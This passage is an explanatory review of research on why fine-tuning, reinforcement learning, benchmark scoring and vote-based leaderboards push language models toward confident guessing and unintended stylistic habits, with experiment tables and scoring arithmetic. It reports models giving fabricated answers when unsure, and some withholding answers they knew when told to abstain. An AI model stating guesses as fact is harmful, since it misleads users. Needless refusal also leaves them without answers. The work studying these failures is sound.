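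Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original. They first reproduced the effect on newer Qwen and Llama models. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

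They then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were new to the model, so if fine-tuning taught it a general habit of answering without knowledge, both should reduce accuracy equally. But after fine-tuning on a million new facts, the name-like places had cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by at most 4.

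Accuracy also fell more when the invented names more closely resembled real ones. In a run with 10,000 new facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two fragments of each invented name with pieces of code. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points with the full names, 7.2 with one fragment replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 with pure codes. This order matched how closely the model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

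Their explanation is that new facts go into the same store as old ones. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old subject by

η × (push towards the new answer) × (overlap between the two subjects),

where η is the learning rate and the overlap measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two names are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After many such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". A code has much less overlap with Milan, so the same lesson does little harm.

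This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. Codes are easy to tell apart from city names, so a model could learn to make up answers about codes without doing so for cities. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got that question right before fine-tuning, but the conjecture about guessing mainly concerns questions the model could never answer. For those questions, the important measure is how often the model abstains, which they did not report measuring. Both explanations may be right. Interference would explain why the model forgets where Milan is, while the "I don't know" experiment shows that examples also affect whether a model answers at all.

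If interference accounts for much of the effect, SFT causes some false statements through a mechanism specific to facts. Confusing Milan with Bergadena has no obvious connection to overusing "underscore" or bullet points.

Kaplan and colleagues also showed that a model can learn the form of its examples without learning the new facts in them. They updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and froze the feed-forward layers, which earlier research associates with stored facts. This model learned the question-and-answer format and got 94.6% of the known training questions right, but learned only 1.0% of the new facts. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training data was 93.1%, compared with 78.0% when they updated the whole network.

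### Imitating ChatGPT's manner

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, measured style and factual accuracy in the same set of experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA, an early Meta base model, on conversations that people had had with ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens. They then compared the new models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. As a ceiling, they compared ChatGPT with a second answer of its own:

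| Measure | LLaMA, no imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17% to 10% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% in the 13-billion-parameter one. ChatGPT scored 31%. One imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had ChatGPT's usual overview, list and closing summary, but was completely wrong.

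When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same base models on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 short factual questions, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. The teacher and training method were the same as when accuracy fell, so the fall came from the choice of examples, not from imitating ChatGPT as such.

The result has some weaknesses as evidence about hallucination. Natural Questions credits only exact matches, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for a correct answer in the wrong form. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks. They also compared the models' style with ChatGPT's, not people's, so the table shows that SFT can transfer a style, but it doesn't show how much of that style was unintended.

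These experiments suggest how one example answer can contribute to both hallucination and unintended style. An opening such as "Certainly!" or a closing paragraph that starts with "Overall" recurs in thousands of examples, as spelling patterns do in pretraining, whereas a fact about an obscure battle, like a person's birthday, may occur only once. The authoritative tone was already in place after 20 million tokens, and the Qwen model learned its answer format in the first one or two passes, before it had learned most of the new facts. A model therefore learns the layout and tone of an answer about the battle almost at once. Until it has learned the fact, the example mainly trains it to give a definite answer in that tone to a question it can't answer.

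The finding that Unknown facts did no harm before the model learned them seems to count against this. But the models in that comparison always answered, so the test could not show whether they were becoming less likely to abstain.

If this account is right, a model can learn both failures from the same example, but developers can fix them separately. They can replace an unknown fact with "I don't know" or delete the opener, and neither edit requires the other. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta kept the instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3 consistent with what the models had learned in pretraining. If Meta did the same for Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, this did not prevent the 29-fold rise in "underscore" that Juzek and Ward found in that model.

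The same separation may hold for ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They compared standard SFT with training only the attention layers, and with self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier snapshot of itself. Another language model judged how often it preferred the answers:

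| Training | Judge preferred the answer | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard SFT made the answers more popular but slightly less accurate, while the other two methods improved both, so the gain in approval did not require a loss of accuracy. The two columns come from different points in training, and a judge's preference does not measure how many stylistic artefacts an answer contains. Self-distillation holds the model close to a snapshot that has already begun to learn from the examples, so it might well preserve any verbal habits the snapshot had picked up. Counting overused words in the output of these four models would be an easy way to check.

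### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess even when no human rates its answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" received 0. All the problems had solutions, so refusing was never rewarded. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, its attempts receive an average reward of 0.1, so training shifts probability from refusals to attempts.

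They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. One was based on a problem in which someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers. They removed the information about where the run starts, so the average of the remaining numbers no longer determines which one is missing. After standard training, a model assumed that the run had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusal rates fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after, although every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

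Song and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to write these versions and judged 87% of a sample to be properly unanswerable. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result after standard training and after training with the unanswerable problems:

| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) | Accuracy on competition maths (AMC 2023) |
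|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The change in data restored refusals in three of the four models but modestly reduced accuracy on most tests. The small mathematics model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. With 50% unanswerable problems, its refusal rate reached about 95%, but its average accuracy on solvable problems fell from a peak of about 49% to 43%.

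The result for factual questions is harder to interpret, because the 99% score could reflect either good judgement or excessive caution. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100% on the unanswerable ones. Song and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because the models were trained only on mathematics. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were also mathematical, so they don't show whether the models would still answer factual questions that have answers.

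Other studies also found that training can reduce abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of two pairs of models, in which fine-tuning for reasoning weakened abstention by 24% on average. It also describes a study by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call unavailable tools, even though the training data contained no tools.

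Song and colleagues based the reward only on the final answer, so at least one cause of hallucination in post-training doesn't require a preference for a polished style. They did not measure whether the prose also changed.

### Rewards for honest doubt

Instead of adding unanswerable questions, developers can reward a model for reporting how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used the reward

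R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns only −0.01.

Suppose that an answer has probability p of being correct. Its average reward is

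p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model maximizes its average reward by reporting its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 30%. If the model reports these chances honestly, its average reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Claiming certainty about the first lowers the average to 0.20. If the model guesses an unknown birthday with full confidence, its average reward is about −0.99, but if it gives the same date with a confidence of 1/365, the average is almost zero.

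Not every scoring rule for forecasts works here. Damani and colleagues point out that adding a logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, can reward deliberate mistakes. Then an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model reports its confidence honestly. The model would earn more, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

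They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They compared the new reward with one that paid only for correctness:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
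| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward made calibration worse on the other tests, whereas the combined reward halved the base model's calibration error there without reducing accuracy.

But the two trained models gave wrong answers about equally often on the original task (37.0% and 37.9%). The combined reward changed how wrong answers were presented. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 10% is not presented as fact, so it no longer counts as a hallucination if the user sees the figure and takes it into account. A company that displayed only the answer would lose most of the benefit.

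For a variant trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues began with SFT on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, with the analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on tests outside mathematics dropped significantly. They think forgetting may be the cause. SFT on examples meant to teach honesty can apparently do the same kind of damage as SFT on new facts.

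*TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two of four answers are wrong and two are abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training reinforces the abstentions. If errors and abstentions received the same reward, all four answers would score the same and the model would learn nothing from the question. If three answers are correct and one is an abstention, the average is 0.75, so training discourages the abstention.

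The reward should therefore teach a model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right. Consistent with this, *TruthRL* reports that during training, abstention rose steadily on one group of questions and fell on another. The method is limited because training cannot reinforce an abstention that the model never produces.

A recent small-scale test was less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions with rewards that penalised errors enough to make answering worthwhile only above a stated level of confidence. They tried four versions of the training, each with three random seeds, and found no consistent gain from any of the changes they compared. The models may have needed more training, and the results are hard to compare with those of *TruthRL*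 because the data and grading differ.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which answers to show. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, they compared the selector with a filter based on the original model's own estimate of whether each answer was right. The selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 correct answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong answers in both cases. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains.

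The selector changes which answers users see but not their wording. It shows that developers can reduce the number of false answers without changing the model's style, though it doesn't show that hallucination and unintended style came from different causes.

### Training against overused phrases

The reverse test is to train away a habit of style and see whether factual errors change. *Antislop* (Paech et al., 2025) comes close to this. It identifies phrases that a model uses far more often than people do, some of them over 1,000 times as often. Its training method then adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens where these phrases occur, so that alternatives become more likely. This cut the overused phrases by about 90%, while scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed the same or improved. DPO removed fewer of the phrases and made the writing worse.

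Training can remove most of a model's stock phrases without much loss of knowledge. But GSM8K and MMLU give no credit for abstaining, as Ravikumar points out, so these scores don't measure whether the model hallucinated more or less often afterward.

Even a finding that false claims did not change would not show whether they and the stock phrases had the same original cause, because the method is designed to alter only a few tokens. If a biased reward had produced both, removing the phrases afterwards would still leave the false claims in place.

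The experiments on hallucination, in turn, mostly did not measure style. Gekhman and colleagues, Song and colleagues, Damani and colleagues, *TruthRL* and Terven and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence or abstention, but did not count overused words or formatting. Kaplan and colleagues came no closer to measuring style than a judge's overall preference. Gudibande and colleagues measured both style and factual accuracy, but changed the example answers as a whole, so they could not tell which part of an answer affected which result.

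None of these experiments removed a reward model's penalty for hedging and then trained a language model with that reward model. Doing so would test more directly for a shared cause.

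## How benchmarks and leaderboards score guessing and style

Song and colleagues' models learned to guess because a correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. Most benchmarks use the same scoring rule, so developers who select models by benchmark score could encourage guessing even if no training reward did.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, that answer earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays gets about one point, with no penalty for the roughly 364 wrong dates, while a model that always answers "I don't know" gets none. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, abstaining is never the best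 choice under such a rule.

A penalty for errors changes this. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty therefore sets how confident a model should be before it answers. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint from OpenAI gives this penalty as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. If it is only 70% sure, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain.

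A test can have the same effect without negative marks if "I don't know" earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0. If t is 0.75, abstaining guarantees 0.75 points, so answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Some exams for people use one of these scoring methods, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when wrong answers carry no penalty, although gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. With a 3-point penalty, they score −201 and −56. A model that always said "I don't know" would score 0, which is higher than both models' scores under either penalty.

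Accuracy also depends on how often a model guesses. In a separate run by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. When the models were told that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so abstaining on most of those questions was reasonable.

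### Ten popular benchmarks

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each rank models on a single test. SWE-bench uses programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam uses expert-level questions.

OpenAI's preprint reports that nine of the ten benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. Multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro have no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench checks whether a model's patch passes a set of tests, so a model gets the same score for reporting that it couldn't find the bug as for submitting a patch that doesn't work.

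The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with a hallucination.

The review covered only ten benchmarks, and the field has changed since then. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, stopped updating in 2025. HELM also includes tests outside its main leaderboard in which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. A software patch that fails its tests is not quite the same as a false statement presented as fact. The review is therefore good evidence that the most prominent scores rarely rewarded abstention, but weaker evidence that all of them encouraged hallucination.

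Most of these tests can't reward an unintended style, because the grader compares an answer with a key or runs code. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, scores layout, but only layout that the prompt asks for. Style can more easily affect scores on the four tests that use a language model as a grader, which include WildBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematics problems. A grader like that could reward a wrong answer because of its length, which would make it a shared cause of guessing and wordiness.

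### A check that reduces errors and lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models. The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained.

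They ran the experiment with the usual questions and again with the scoring rule stated in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without and then with the check. Each error rate is a model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1, so it is correct only to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Errors, rule not stated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
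|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with seven right ones. Most users would probably accept that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see it drop from 0.49 to 0.42. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9.

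At a penalty of zero, the prompt told the model never to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of testing for agreement. The small gains in that column therefore come from having two attempts rather than from abstaining.

At a penalty of 1, the check also helped when the prompt didn't include the scoring rule. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, close to the 0.30 it reached with the rule stated, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the rule does, however, let a benchmark keep accuracy as its headline score without putting models that normally abstain at a disadvantage. An instruction to guess alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46.

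With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty and the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

### Whether developers select for guessing

OpenAI's post about the research claims that evaluations contribute to hallucinations through selection, although they "do not directly cause hallucinations". On this account, developers who keep whatever scores well end up with models that guess.

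Part of this is well supported. The arithmetic shows that accuracy favours guessing, the review shows that prominent benchmarks use accuracy, and the experiment shows that a developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject at least one useful one. Developers also publish these scores. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

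Kalai and colleagues don't report any case in which a developer rejected a more cautious model because of its scores, though three of the four have worked at OpenAI and may well know of some. In one public case, OpenAI released the more cautious model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

Selecting among finished versions of a model by score probably has a weaker effect than the training reward in Song and colleagues' experiment. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model after every batch of answers, whereas a developer comparing finished versions can only choose among differences that already exist. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would need records of the versions that developers rejected, or an experiment in which two teams start with the same candidates and select by different scores.

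### Users don't state a penalty

Stating the scoring rule makes a test fair, but people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model could follow every stated threshold perfectly and still guess when the prompt doesn't mention one. Developers would still have to decide how cautious the model should be by default, and the right level depends on the question. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people an elevator can carry.

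Users may also dislike being told "I don't know". The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked answers down more for refusing a reasonable request than for any other fault. If users react the same way, developers might have a commercial reason to prefer a model that guesses, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

Their dislike could be reasonable if the model withholds answers it knows. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* using PopQA, a question set that emphasises obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they then made it give its best guess to see whether it had been right to abstain.

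Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered about 97 of every 100 questions, getting 45 right and 52 wrong. When instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29, getting 23 right and 6 wrong, so it also lost about half of its correct answers. Under the same instruction, the small model Llama-3-8B answered just 0.2% of the questions.

Zong and colleagues' own prompt stated that a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. It also asked for a confidence estimate and listed principles such as telling the truth. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above 0.7. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 questions, 36 correctly and 20 incorrectly. It withheld 19% of the answers it would have got right.

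Across the tests, stating the payoffs improved decisions about when to answer more than the other two parts of the prompt did. This supports stating the stakes, though GPT-5 mini was still overconfident, since about 36% of the answers it chose to give were wrong. A simple cut-off on its stated confidence did slightly better, with 32% of the displayed answers wrong.

### Leaderboards based on votes

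Tests with an answer key mostly ignore style, but human voters can see it. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then estimates each model's strength with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the usual preference model for training a reward model:

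log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = β_A − β_B,

where β is a model's strength.

This strength includes everything that wins votes. In a blog post about the problem, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, imagines one model that is accurate but terse and another that is often wrong but writes long, flowery answers with attractive formatting. Its solution is to add style to the regression:

log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

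Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or amount of formatting, and each γ is that feature's effect on votes.

Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A writes longer answers, which adds 0.4 to the right-hand side. A will win about 60% of the votes. The first regression estimates A's strength as 0.4 higher than B's, while the second estimates equal strengths and attributes the 0.4 to length. The second regression can separate strength from length because a model's answers vary in length across comparisons, so the data show how votes between the same two models change with length.

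The ranking changed when Arena, as the site is now called, used a regression to control for length and formatting. This is evidence that leaderboard positions partly reflect style, but it doesn't show that voters were wrong to care about style. A longer answer may be more complete, in which case the regression would count some real quality as style.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar adjustment to a benchmark judged by a language model. The adjustment increased the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 and made it harder to raise a model's score by lengthening its answers. But Arena's own rankings did not yet control for style, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the adjusted scores were free of style bias. It may mean only that the automated judge had favoured long answers more than people did.

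The best-known case of a developer entering a special version came in April 2025, when Meta submitted a variant of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the public version. This is more direct evidence of selection than anything in the benchmark review, because Meta chose which variant voters would see. But the case concerns conversational style, and a high vote count doesn't show whether the variant made more or fewer false statements than the public version.

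Leaderboards have since added more controls. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added a control for emoji counts and emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. Arena said it would extend this control to every category of its leaderboard, but cautioned that positive answers might also be better. Another vote-based leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, controls for answer length, formatting and loading time.

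None of these controls accounts for how confidently an answer is worded or whether it is true. If voters miss errors in assertive text, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, a confident false answer can still win after the adjustment. Voting is therefore a plausible shared cause of hallucination and unintended style, because the same vote can reward both a false claim and its formatting. Researchers could test this by fact-checking a sample of the answers and adding errors and confident wording to the regression.

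### Why one test might fix "Certainly" but not guessing

OpenAI's preprint includes a brief argument that hallucination and unintended style differ at the selection stage. If a model starts too many answers with "Certainly", a developer can add one test that counts the word, and dropping the word has little effect on other scores. But a new hallucination test would conflict with most existing tests, which reward guessing. The later journal article does not include this passage.

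Suppose a developer averages ten benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for abstaining. On each of the nine, the model is unsure about 20% of the questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of those correctly. If it abstains instead of guessing, it loses an average of five points per benchmark, or 45 in total. If the tenth benchmark is a new hallucination test, the model's score on it has to rise by more than 45 points to raise the average. If the tenth is the "Certainly" test, any improvement raises the average.

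The preprint has no measurements to support the claim about "Certainly", but the claim fits the finding in *Antislop* that training could remove most of a model's overused phrases without lowering its test scores.

The contrast is weaker for other features of style. Length and formatting affect votes, so a developer who shortens answers or removes formatting may rank lower on a leaderboard that doesn't control for style. That would make these habits hard to correct for much the same reason as guessing. It is also odd that companies still write system prompts against words like "genuinely" if one test would be enough. Perhaps they have no such test, or perhaps new overused words appear as fast as developers remove the old ones.

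The argument is also mostly about why the failures persist, not how they began. Preference training could have produced both the opener and the confident guesses, even if benchmarks later encouraged only the guesses.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Some newer benchmarks separate wrong answers from abstentions. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain traction, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) covers two that make this distinction. One is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and answering raises a model's expected score only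 above a confidence threshold of 50%.

When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Only four of the 40 models tested had positive scores.

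Scores have risen considerably since then. On a 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, led with a score of 43 and 65% accuracy. Claude Opus 5 came second with a score of 37 and 61% accuracy. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, about 22% for Fable 5 and 24% for Opus 5.

The company's "hallucination rate" instead divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Fable 5 answered 65% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, so its rate is 22/(100 − 65), or about 63%. The table shows how much the choice of denominator changes the result. The last row comes from a different test, so the models are not comparable across rows.

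| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5, AA-Omniscience | 65% | 22% | about 25% | about 63% |

A user who wants to know how often an answer will be false needs the number of wrong answers as a share of all answers given. The rate in the last column is more useful for studying whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, but it can be misleading on its own. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It could achieve that by abstaining on nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, even if it answered few correctly. A model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and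 still give few wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis has since revised AA-Omniscience and now reports a "Net Score", so later results may not be comparable with these. The test also counts towards the company's general ranking of models. According to Raschka, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the score in version 5.0 of that ranking, and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. Models therefore now get some credit for not guessing in a widely followed general ranking, which they did not in nine of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 review.

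How much it discourages guessing depends on the model. Let a be a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions. If the revised test keeps the same denominator, turning a few abstentions into answers raises the combined score only when those answers have a probability of being right above

1 / (2(1 − a) + 1 − h).

For a model with an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 30%, the threshold is about 43%. For a model with Fable 5's results, it is about 93%, because each extra wrong answer is a larger share of the few questions it hasn't answered correctly. The ranking would therefore reward the weaker model for some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right, but penalise the stronger one for answers that are 90% likely to be correct.

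## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can test whether hallucination and unintended style depend on the same features inside the network by recording a model's internal state as it writes, changing part of that state, and seeing which behaviours change.

### Finding a direction and testing it

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) finds the direction for a style much as Fein and colleagues found one for hedging. It subtracts the average activations for contrasting texts from the average for texts in that style. If each token had only two numbers, and formal texts averaged (3, 1) and casual texts (1, 2), the direction for formality would be (2, −1).

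Researchers can read a direction by measuring how far the activations for a new text point along it, but this shows only that the direction and the style occur together. To test whether the direction affects the output, they remove it from the activations while the model writes or add a multiple of it, which is called steering. If steering with the direction makes the text more formal and steering with random directions of the same size doesn't, the direction has some causal effect.

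A sparse autoencoder can find directions without researchers first choosing a pair of styles. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

### Hallucination as a failed check on familiarity

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature found by the autoencoders was active for known names of all four kinds, such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for unknown names, such as "Turquoise Submarine" and Wilson Brown, a made-up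 player.

On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model abstain almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it abstain much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, but reduced abstention only slightly across all the questions.

The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, but steering with them changed the chat model's answers. Pretraining therefore seems to have produced a signal of familiarity, which the model seems to have learned in post-training to use when deciding whether to abstain.

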